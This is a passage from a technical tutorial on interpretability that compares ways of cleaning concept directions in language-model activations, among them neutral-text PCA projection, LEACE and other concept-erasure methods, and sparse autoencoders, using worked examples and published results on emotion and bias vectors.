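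A researcher with a real model doesn't know θ or the size of the contamination, and can't infer either from the share of the vector that the cleanup removes. In the two cases above, the projection removed 85% and 98% of the squared length of **v** + 2**u**. The first removal helped and the second did harm, although both percentages would suggest heavy contamination.

### Better scores from a worse direction

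Cleaning can make a direction a better detector even when it moves the direction away from the concept. The table shows the contaminated vector **v** + 2**u** before and after projecting out **u**, for different overlaps between nuisance and concept. The AUROC is for new texts in which length and sadness are unrelated.

| Cosine of **u** with **v** | Cosine with concept, before | Cosine with concept, after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
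|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

In the last row, the AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.73 although the cleaned vector points in nearly the wrong direction. This happens because an activation's dot product with a cleaned vector equals the cleaned activation's dot product with the raw vector, so variation along **u** no longer affects the score. The projection removes most of the concept's signal, but also all of a much larger source of noise. This would also explain why cleaning made the scores in Claude steadier from token to token.

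This benefit does not extend to steering. If we push the activations one unit along the cleaned vector in the last row, they move only 0.44 units along **v**. So a higher AUROC after cleanup is not evidence that the cleaned vector is closer to the concept direction.

In the terms of the previous section, cleanup moves a vector from the pattern towards the filter. The filter divides the part of Δ along each principal component of the within-class covariance by the variance along that component. Cleanup removes the parts along the leading neutral components, as if the variance there were infinite, and leaves the rest unchanged, as if the variance were equal along all the other components. In the running example, the cleaned vector is (0, 1), which is almost identical to the filter, (0.003, 1.000).

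*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* proposes a gentler method for word vectors, which shrinks every component instead of deleting a few. It multiplies the part of the vector along a component with variance *s* by λ/(*s* + λ), so high-variance components shrink most and low-variance ones hardly change. Applying this to a difference of means Δ, using the covariance *S*_b of neutral text, gives a direction proportional to (*S*_b + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ. This is the family of directions Sadeghi and Becker measured, with the covariance taken from neutral text. They found that steering worked best with much less shrinkage than detection did, which is a reason to be cautious about deleting components entirely when steering.

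### What the neutral text has to satisfy

Projecting out the leading principal components of neutral text recovers the concept direction if the concept doesn't vary in that text, the components capture nuisance variation, and the concept direction is nearly orthogonal to them.

The first condition requires only that the concept be constant across the neutral texts, because PCA subtracts the mean. Leaving the concept out is the easiest way to keep it constant. For Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell had Claude write 500 neutral dialogues, five on each of the 100 story topics, and screened them for emotional content. If the concept does vary, the effect depends on the other sources of variance. In the running example, a "neutral" set in which half the texts were sad would still do no harm, because text length dominates and PC1 stays within a sixth of a degree of **u**. But if the nuisance were only half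 as strong as the concept, PC1 of the same set would be almost exactly **v**, and cleanup would delete nearly all of the concept.

The neutral text must also contain the nuisance. The emotion vectors come from short fiction, while the neutral transcripts are conversations with an AI assistant. If stories about fear are often set at night and the conversations rarely mention the time of day, no leading component will represent night, so the projection will leave it in the fear vector. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

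Researchers have mostly assumed the second condition without checking it. Hollowell (2026) writes in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* that the dominant directions of neutral text most likely encode frequency, length and formatting, but adds that he did not measure what they contain. Mu and Viswanath did plot their components against word frequency. A similar check for a language model would correlate each component's scores with text length, format and topic, which takes very little compute once the activations exist. An unchecked component could well represent something related to emotion, because neutral conversations can still vary in politeness or formality, and the model may represent warmth along a direction that overlaps with these.

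The third condition is the hardest to verify because the true direction is unknown. The best available evidence is how much of a vector the projection removes and whether the remainder does better than the original vector on independent tests.

### Gemma: a modest removal with modest effects

In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the cleanup removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors. It removed no signal if that 18% was all nuisance, but if the raw vectors were exactly right, it reduced their overall cosine with the true directions to about 0.91. We can't tell from the 18% figure which case is closer to the truth, but the overlap is larger than chance would produce. PCA on 500 dialogues, with one averaged activation for each, gives at most 499 components, and because the leading ones explain the most variance, no more than 250 are needed to explain 50% of it. Projecting out 250 components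 would remove at most about 5% of the squared length of vectors pointing in random directions in Gemma's 4,608-dimensional space. We should expect some overlap beyond chance, since activations on stories and dialogues probably both vary mainly in a small part of the space.

Hollowell also reports how well the first two principal components of the emotion vectors matched human ratings, with and without cleaning:

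| Correlation with human ratings | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 with valence, layer 31 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PC2 with arousal, layer 31 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| PC1 with valence, token embeddings | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PC2 with arousal, token embeddings | 0.28 | 0.18 |

At layer 31, both correlations rose slightly. The comparison uses only 45 rated emotions, and the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation is 0.54 to 0.85, so a change of 0.04 is weak evidence of improvement. The small change is consistent with the remark about Claude that the main findings hold with or without the projection.

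In the token embeddings, cleaning improved the match with valence and worsened the match with arousal. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal because arousal is nearly absent from the embeddings, but the correlation of 0.18 behind that conclusion was measured after cleaning. The correlation before cleaning was 0.28, which is still far below the 0.62 at layer 31, so the conclusion probably holds, but cleaning caused part of the apparent absence.

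The later study repeated the analysis in six Gemma 2 models of three sizes, each time projecting out components computed from the model's own activations on the neutral dialogues. PC1 correlated with valence at between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six. The error bars come from resampling the stories while keeping the neutral components fixed, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of neutral text. Hollowell also describes work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who cleaned a direction for pain in a similar way in 25 models. The cleaned direction separated painful sentences from matched controls with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00.

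The choice of neutral text may matter more when the set is small. Van der Ben and colleagues analysed both Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with two sets of stories, one written by each model. The best correlation between PC1 and valence was at least 0.72 in every combination of model and story set. The best correlation between PC2 and arousal was 0.41–0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's. They attribute this difference to the emotion stories. But each model apparently also wrote the 40 neutral stories for its set, so changing the set also changed which components the cleanup removed. Using the same neutral stories throughout would separate the two explanations.

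### Qwen2.5: one component with 99% of the variance

Cleanup made a much larger difference in an experiment by Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments with emotion labels. For each of eight emotions, they subtracted the average of the other seven emotions' means from that emotion's mean. They then cleaned these vectors with the components of 12,810 comments labelled neutral, and compared raw and cleaned vectors on several tests:

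| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC for the eight emotions | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with sentiment direction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Steering effect on sentiment | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment accuracy, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Sentiment accuracy, film reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

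The AUROC is an average over all layers, and the other rows are for one selected layer in each model. At those layers, the first principal component of the neutral text explained 99.74% of the variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one, so the 50% rule removed only that component. Khan and colleagues point out that any threshold from 30% to 70% would have done the same. The same is true of any threshold up to 99%.

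A component this dominant suggests massive activations. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the ordinary tokens of each comment, and Qwen2.5 puts no special token in front of the text, so the averages include the first token and probably track text length. Sofroniew and colleagues started at the 50th token, as did Hollowell, which avoided most of this problem and may be why projecting out the components changed so little in Claude and Gemma. Leaving out the first token before averaging might have produced much of the same improvement in Qwen2.5. Comparing the two remedies would be a simple way to test this explanation.

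As in the running example, the rise in AUROC doesn't establish that the vectors moved closer to the true emotion directions.

The next two rows of the table are better evidence. Khan and colleagues averaged the vectors for the four positive emotions and subtracted the average for the four negative ones to get a valence direction. They compared it with the difference of means between positive and negative tweets, which came from a separate dataset with its own labels. Projecting out the neutral-text components raised the cosine between the two from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model. The raw valence direction must have pointed mostly along something unrelated to sentiment, which the projection removed.

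To test steering, Khan and colleagues added each direction to the activations, scaled to 5% of each token's activation length, and measured the change in the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" as a label. Before cleaning, the valence direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions. After cleaning, it had more effect than any of them, and for tweets it nearly matched the direction estimated from the sentiment labels. When the length is fixed, a vector that points mostly along a dominant nuisance direction has only a small component along the concept, and removing the nuisance makes that component larger. They chose the layers by the performance of the cleaned vectors, which may have favoured those vectors in this comparison. The AUROC figures don't have this problem because they cover every layer.

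Khan and colleagues scored each text on all eight emotion vectors and trained a sentiment classifier on the scores. Cleaning slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy in both models and on both datasets. This is probably because each raw score contains some of the dominant component, and a classifier can already weight the eight scores so that these contributions cancel. Cleaning then adds no information and may discard a little that is useful. Cleaning therefore helps most when a researcher uses a single vector, as in scoring or steering, and stops helping when a trained classifier can combine several.

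A test that deleted the emotion vectors from the activations supports the same conclusion. In the smaller model, deleting the space spanned by the raw vectors reduced accuracy on tweets by 2.4 percentage points more than deleting a random space, with the size of the change to the activations held equal. For the cleaned vectors, the difference was 2.2 points. In the larger model, the differences were 1.1 points for the raw vectors and 1.2 for the cleaned ones. As a group, the eight raw vectors therefore affect sentiment about as much as the eight cleaned ones, even though each raw vector is a much worse detector of its emotion.

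### Removing what the emotions have in common

There is at least a reason to believe that the leading components of neutral text are nuisances. Some methods instead take the components from the emotional data themselves, where that reason doesn't apply.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of responses to the same scenario, one neutral and one emotional, and subtracts the neutral activation from the emotional one. It then subtracts each emotion's average difference, runs PCA on what remains for all the emotions together, and projects out the leading components, which it treats as variation between scenarios. Each emotion's vector is the first principal component of the remainder for that emotion. As written, these formulas have the same flaw as PCA on centred pairs, because subtracting the average difference removes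 the shift the emotion causes. The vectors still raised the emotional intensity of three models' responses by 17–21% at the strongest setting, as judged by another language model. Either the code differs from the formulas, or some scenarios brought out the emotion much more strongly than others, leaving enough variation for PCA to find.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, removed a direction that several emotions share in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli computed vectors for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech by subtracting the average activation for neutral recordings from the average for each emotion. When Kuli steered the model towards anger or surprise, a separate emotion classifier more often labelled its speech as happy. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise had cosines of 0.89–0.94 with the shared direction, which was the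 first principal component of the four vectors, computed without centring. The sadness vector had a cosine of only 0.245 with it.

If this common direction were a nuisance, projecting it out should separate the three emotions. Kuli kept different fractions of each vector's component along it, rescaled the vectors to the same length and steered the model again. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended emotion:

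| Share of common component kept | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the common component made anger clearer in speech steered towards anger. The probability of happiness fell from 0.334 to 0.162, so anger became the most likely label for the first time. Removing the whole component almost eliminated anger, which suggests that the common direction carries much of what makes speech sound angry. Steering towards surprise had also failed, and every removal made that result worse. Happiness was already the most likely label for speech steered towards happiness.

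Fully removing the common direction was so destructive because a vector keeps only 1 − cos² of its squared length, where cos is its cosine with that direction. Vectors with a cosine of 0.89–0.94 keep just 12–21%. Rescaling them to full strength then multiplies everything left, including estimation errors, by between two and three. The vector for sadness keeps 94% of its squared length, so it hardly changes.

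The common direction also seems to contain both nuisance variation and part of the concept. When Kuli estimated the vectors for different emotions from different speakers, the cosines between them fell by about a third, so part of the similarity came from using the same voices. The rest may be something the three emotions share, such as high arousal. Projection can't separate the two parts because they lie along the same direction. The best share of the common component to keep was half for anger, a quarter for happiness, none for sadness and all for surprise.

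## Erasing a nuisance that has been labelled

Neutral-text cleanup uses PCA to guess where the nuisance lies. Often we already know each text's source, language or author, so we can instead find whatever in the activations predicts that label and remove it. This is called concept erasure. Most of its methods come from fairness research, which aims to stop classifiers from using gender or race, but they can also clean activations before we estimate a concept direction.

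### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the nuisance label from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every activation, so that this classifier becomes useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

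"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection on GloVe vectors for words labelled as leaning male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the label had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas projecting out ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%.

INLP needs many rounds because each round removes the filter, the direction that best detects the nuisance, rather than the pattern, the direction along which the nuisance moves activations. In the running example, the best linear predictor of text length points along (0.989, −0.148), tilted slightly away from **u** to cancel the influence of sadness. Projecting out this direction leaves one coordinate, which still has a correlation of 0.73 with text length. A second round would delete that coordinate too, which would also erase sadness.

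Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, instead projected out the difference between the two groups' means. One such projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from predicting the group, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that one projection is enough. No linear classifier can beat the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if all the labelled groups have the same mean activation. Convex losses include those normally used to train linear classifiers. For such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. When the groups share one mean, the classifier therefore can do no better than if every input were that mean.

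Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

1. Compute the mean **m** and covariance matrix *C* of the activations, and the covariance of each activation entry with the label.
2. Subtract **m** and multiply by *C*^(−1/2). This "whitens" the data, giving them variance 1 in every direction.
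3. In the whitened space, project out the directions that covary with the label.
4. Undo the whitening and add **m** back.

For two groups whose means differ by **δ**, these steps reduce to

*r*(**a**) = **a** − [**δ**ᵀ*C*⁻¹(**a** − **m**) / (**δ**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**δ**)] **δ**

The fraction uses the filter *C*⁻¹**δ** to measure how much of the nuisance an activation contains, and the formula subtracts that much of the pattern **δ**. An orthogonal projection would use **δ** for both steps. LEACE's projection is oblique, meaning that it moves activations along **δ** onto a plane that is usually not perpendicular to **δ**.

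The oblique projection moves points less on average because making the means equal only requires sending **δ** to zero, which leaves us free to choose where the points land. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate *x* and the label *z* are independent and each is +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is *x* + *z*. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to 0, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with *x*, which also contains no information about *z*, and the mean squared change is only 1.

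In the running example, projecting out **u** sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE, fitted to text length, sets it to 0.15 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of it from the second. Since sadness affects both coordinates, this estimate restores some of the sadness that lay along **u**. The resulting concept direction has a cosine of 0.99 with **v**, compared with 0.95 after the orthogonal projection. For a continuous label such as text length, LEACE's guarantee covers only least-squares regression.

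LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds without finishing. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. It rose to 3.24 with an orthogonal method that also equalises the means, which means that much of that method's damage was unrelated to parts of speech. However, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and in some models the activations grew without limit until Belrose and colleagues mixed in part of the orthogonal projection.

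### Document embeddings from mixed sources

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested LEACE on ten embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They pooled documents from different sources or languages, fitted LEACE to the source or language labels, and compared clustering and search before and after the erasure.

One group of datasets consisted of US bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders, sorted into 21 policy topics. The measure was purity, the share of documents that belong to the commonest topic in their cluster. The other group paired documents about the same event: summaries of US Supreme Court cases from different publishers, news stories in different languages, and Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian. Here the measure was Recall@1, how often a document's nearest neighbour is its counterpart. These are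 some of the results for E5-large, a multilingual model:

| Task | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Purity, bills and newspapers | 0.224 | 0.373 |
| Recall@1, LexisNexis and Wikipedia case summaries | 0.209 | 0.381 |
| Recall@1, English and non-English news | 0.436 | 0.592 |
| Recall@1, German and Italian court summaries | 0.175 | 0.826 |

All ten models improved on nearly every task, but the gains depend on what the model already represents. On the German–Italian task, MiniLM, a small model, improved only from 0.003 to 0.023, presumably because it had never learned to give German and Italian texts similar representations.

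In one model's embeddings of the German and French summaries, PC1 separated the two languages almost exactly. Across the paired datasets, PC1's share of the variance correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. This correlation fits the idea that erasure helps most when the nuisance dominates the variance, though some of it may arise because percentage gains are largest where recall starts near zero.

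If PC1 is the language direction, one could remove it without using labels. Fan and colleagues tried removing PC1 on the Supreme Court summaries. This worked as well as LEACE for the E5 models. It did not improve MPNet's Recall@1 on the LexisNexis–Wikipedia task, presumably because PC1 did not mainly encode the source. MPNet's Recall@1 was 0.259 originally, 0.257 after removing PC1, and 0.337 with LEACE.

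They also applied the fitted transformations to unrelated search benchmarks. LEACE left the scores almost unchanged, but removing PC1 reduced MiniLM's score on questions about consumer contracts from 0.656 to 0.018. Losing one direction out of 384 is hard to accept as the cause of so large a drop, and an error in the code may be responsible. The uneven results on the court summaries are therefore a better reason to prefer LEACE.

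LEACE did not help with English news from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a handful of articles. With so few examples per label, the group means are poorly estimated.

### Gender in word vectors

A labelled nuisance can span more than one direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) ran PCA on differences between gendered word pairs, such as "he" minus "she", in three sets of word vectors. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, and the first ten together explained more than 93%. They then projected out more and more of these components and tracked two kinds of bias.

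Removing PC1 reduced direct bias, the average size of the projection of supposedly neutral words onto a gender direction, almost to zero. This is close to inevitable if the gender direction is PC1 or close to it. Associative bias measures, for example, whether career words have higher cosines with male words than family words do. It fell slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising again as more components were removed, and differed between the three sets. Each further component removed also distorted the vectors more.

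Ravfogel and colleagues had found something similar. After 35 rounds of INLP, three tests of associative bias no longer showed a significant effect. But the correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the share of its neighbours that had originally shared that bias fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Words with the same gender stereotype were still close together, even though no linear classifier could predict their gender. A researcher who measured only direct bias would have stopped after one component and missed the remaining clustering.

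### When the nuisance and the target are correlated

Fan and colleagues justify erasure with a model in which content and source are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that sad texts tend to be longer, so that sadness *y* and length *n* have a correlation ρ. Their covariance with the activations then overlaps, because the activations covary with length along 10**u** + ρ**v**. Any linear map *P* that protects length has to send this vector to zero, so *P***u** = −(ρ/10)*P***v**. Substituting this into the formula for the activations gives

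*P***a** = (*y* − ρ*n*) *P***v** + noise

Erasing length leaves sadness minus the part of it that length predicts. The gap between sad and non-sad texts shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its original size, so at ρ = 0.8 only 36% of it remains. The score also still depends on length, since longer texts now score lower than equally sad shorter ones.

One reply is to erase length separately within sad and non-sad texts, which is called conditional erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, do this with a variant of LEACE that removes the directions along which activations covary with the nuisance inside each target group. In the running example, that is **u** alone. The table compares the two methods by the cosine between the difference of means and **v**, and by the AUROC of the best linear detector of sadness on texts with the same correlation:

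| ρ | Cosine, raw | Cosine, LEACE | Cosine, conditional | AUROC, LEACE | AUROC, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Ordinary LEACE keeps the direction but loses the signal. Conditional LEACE does the reverse because its oblique projection replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction from the second. When sad texts are usually long, that prediction includes the usual extra length for a sad text. This doesn't matter for a detector, but it puts the nuisance back into the difference of means.

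We can avoid this choice by fitting LEACE on a balanced set of texts, selected so that length and sadness are unrelated, and then applying it to all the texts. The cosine is then 0.99 and the AUROC 0.91 in every row. However, when length and sadness are strongly correlated, the data contain few of the texts needed for a balanced set.

Medical images show the same conflict in real embeddings. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the target was a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, the usual treatment for it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The last two rows below measure how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis:

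| AUROC | Raw | LEACE | Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear or nonlinear attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, while the conditional version lowered it by 0.042. The two gave about equal protection within each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that if target and nuisance are associated, an embedding that hides the nuisance from linear classifiers both overall and within each target group must also lose the linear signal for the target. In tests on 85 mostly weakly correlated pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, conditional erasure clearly helped only for the strongly correlated pairs.

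Conditioning doesn't always prevent damage. Ravfogel and colleagues erased race from representations of tweets before predicting sentiment, training each INLP classifier within a single sentiment class. With race balanced across sentiments, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group, it fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop occurred because race helped to predict sentiment in the unbalanced data. But 67% is well below the 75% reached with balanced data, so erasure probably also removed some information about sentiment.

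*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) erases the nuisance while leaving the activations' covariance with a target label unchanged. This is possible unless the activations' covariances with the nuisance and with the target point the same way. It can help when the later layers are frozen, as in a language model. But the paper also proves that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after any projection that collapses the same directions, so the extra constraint doesn't help in that case. It also doesn't help recover a direction, because keeping the covariance with sadness keeps the difference of means, including whatever length has added to it.

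After erasing the nuisance with any method, we have to test the target again, preferably on new data in which the nuisance is balanced. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe can't find the nuisance in the data used for fitting, so confirming this is not a test of the erasure. In the X-ray study, such a probe scored exactly 0.5 even though the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measures performance on other concepts as well as the erased one, which can reveal damage that testing only the nuisance would miss.

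### What nonlinear readers can still recover

LEACE makes the group means equal but leaves differences in spread and shape, which a nonlinear classifier can use. The 35 rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy on gendered words to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. After LEACE was applied to the photographs of faces, linear attackers averaged AUROCs of 0.54–0.55 on new images, while neural networks averaged 0.86–0.90.

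Subtracting each group's own mean can make the nuisance easier to detect. If the label is known for every item, this is the smallest change that equalises the means. But when He and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the X-rays, a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within diagnosis groups rose by 0.07–0.14 above its value on the raw embeddings. The difference between images with and without a tube comes partly from the collapsed lung, so subtracting all of it moves patients with a tube away from patients who have the same diagnosis but no tube.

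Some newer methods target nonlinear readers directly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They find that less is lost in models whose representations separate concepts better. Avitan and colleagues start with LEACE, then repeatedly train a nonlinear probe and move each activation so that the probe fails, but only along directions in which similar natural activations vary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) guarantees erasure against all readers if a network can reconstruct the activations perfectly from the label and a code independent of it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can erase a concept against all readers for arbitrary data without damaging the rest of the activation.

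Linear erasure is often enough for estimating a direction. A difference of means is a linear calculation, so if the nuisance is uncorrelated with the concept, nuisance information that only a nonlinear probe could recover doesn't bias the estimate. However, the network's later layers are nonlinear and may still use a nuisance that no linear probe can find.

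## Sparse dictionaries and how sparse autoencoders learn them

Erasing a nuisance takes a label for the nuisance, and a difference of means takes a label for the concept. Sparse dictionary learning needs neither. It estimates a large set of directions at once, in the hope that the concept and the nuisances will each get their own. The sparse coding model behind it writes an activation as

**a** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

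The unit vectors **d**₁, …, **d**ₘ are the dictionary. The coefficients *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ vary between activations, and nearly all are zero for each activation. We observe only the activations, so we have to estimate both the dictionary and the coefficients.

PCA also writes each activation as a weighted sum of directions. But it returns at most *d* directions, all at right angles to each other, and a typical activation has a nonzero coefficient on every one. A sparse dictionary can have more directions than dimensions, at any angle to each other, as long as each activation uses only a few of them.

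### Two rare concepts 60 degrees apart

The running example doesn't fit this model, because every text has a length and is either sad or not. An example that does fit has two concepts that each occur in 5% of texts, independently of each other. When a concept is present, it adds its unit vector, **d**₁ or **d**₂, to the activation. The two vectors are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. About 90% of the activations are zero, 9.5% equal **d**₁ or **d**₂, and 0.25% equal **d**₁ + **d**₂.

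The variance along a unit vector **w** is proportional to (**w** · **d**₁)² + (**w** · **d**₂)². This sum is 1.25 along **d**₁, but it reaches its maximum of 1.5 along the bisector of the two directions. PC1 is therefore the bisector, which has a cosine of 0.87 with each concept direction. PC2 is perpendicular to PC1 and has an absolute cosine of 0.5 with each, so neither component would match a concept direction even with more data.

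PC1 and PC2 together can reconstruct every activation exactly, and so can the true directions, **d**₁ and **d**₂, so both pairs have zero reconstruction error. But the true directions give a sparser code. Ignoring the small mean that PCA subtracts, a text with only the first concept needs one coefficient with the true directions but two, 0.87 and 0.5, with the principal components. Averaged over all nonzero activations, the true directions need 1.03 coefficients and the principal components need 1.97. A method that looks for the sparsest exact code can therefore recover the true directions. In a scatter plot, the two concepts would appear as points along two lines through the origin, but the covariance matrix doesn't preserve that pattern.

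Other methods also use more than the covariance matrix but make different assumptions. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent and that there are no more sources than dimensions. It looks for directions along which the data differ most from a normal distribution. It could recover both concepts here, but it could not return three concepts in two dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorization assumes that each activation is a sum of non-negative parts. Residual-stream activations contain negative numbers, so most work on activations uses a variant in which only the coefficients must be non-negative, as Barez and colleagues note.

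Early comparisons on language models found no advantage for ICA over sparse autoencoders, but poor convergence may have held ICA back. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on a million GPT-2 Small activations, and it converged fully in only 2 of 12 layers. After they scaled every activation to length 1, which limits the influence of massive activations, it converged in 8. With this and other changes, ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts with a simple classifier that used only a few components. Liu and Han also found that the directions in public sparse dictionaries are much less Gaussian than random directions, even without being trained for this, which suggests that the two methods pick up some of the same structure.

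### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding became prominent through neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned a sparse dictionary for natural images and found that its elements resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

Two decades later, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to word vectors. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately an average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two meanings and trained new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the new GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted averages. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary,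 the similarity was 0.77.

They then learned a dictionary of about 2,000 directions for 300-dimensional word vectors, allowing each word at most five. The words closest to each of the five directions for "tie" were:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first four match recognisable uses of the word, but the opera direction looks like a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions for a word are often wrong, and that allowing more than five often added directions unrelated to any sense. The method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking a word's true senses from a list of 20. It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were correct.

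Their algorithm solves a separate optimisation problem to find each word's coefficients, which is practical for a vocabulary but too slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains a small network to predict the coefficients in one step. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied SAEs to small language models and obtained directions that were easier to interpret than individual neurons. Peng et al. trace the two main ways of enforcing sparsity back to work by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014.

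### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after converting it into an intermediate code. If the code is much shorter than the input, the autoencoder resembles PCA. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code is usually longer than the input but consists mostly of zeros.

The encoder computes the code:

**z** = ReLU(*W***a** + **b**ₑ)

Here *W* is a matrix with one row of weights for each latent, **b**ₑ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the dictionary:

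**â** = *z*₁**d**₁ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ + **b**

Training adjusts the weights, the offsets and the dictionary together to minimise the average of

|**a** − **â**|² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and λ sets its strength. Penalising the number of nonzero latents would encourage sparsity more directly, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and can't be used to train the weights.

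The dictionary directions need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise, the SAE could double the length of every direction and halve every latent. This would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty without making the code sparser. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, rescale the directions to length 1 after every training step.

Each latent therefore has two vectors, its row of encoder weights and its dictionary direction. The encoder weights correspond to the filter and the dictionary direction to the pattern, so the dictionary direction is the one to use for recovering a concept direction. McDougall and colleagues set the two vectors equal at the start of training, then let them diverge.

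### Shrinkage and the sparsity budget

The L1 penalty makes active latents too small. Suppose an activation is exactly *s***d** for one dictionary direction **d**. The loss is then (*s* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at

*z* = *s* − λ/2

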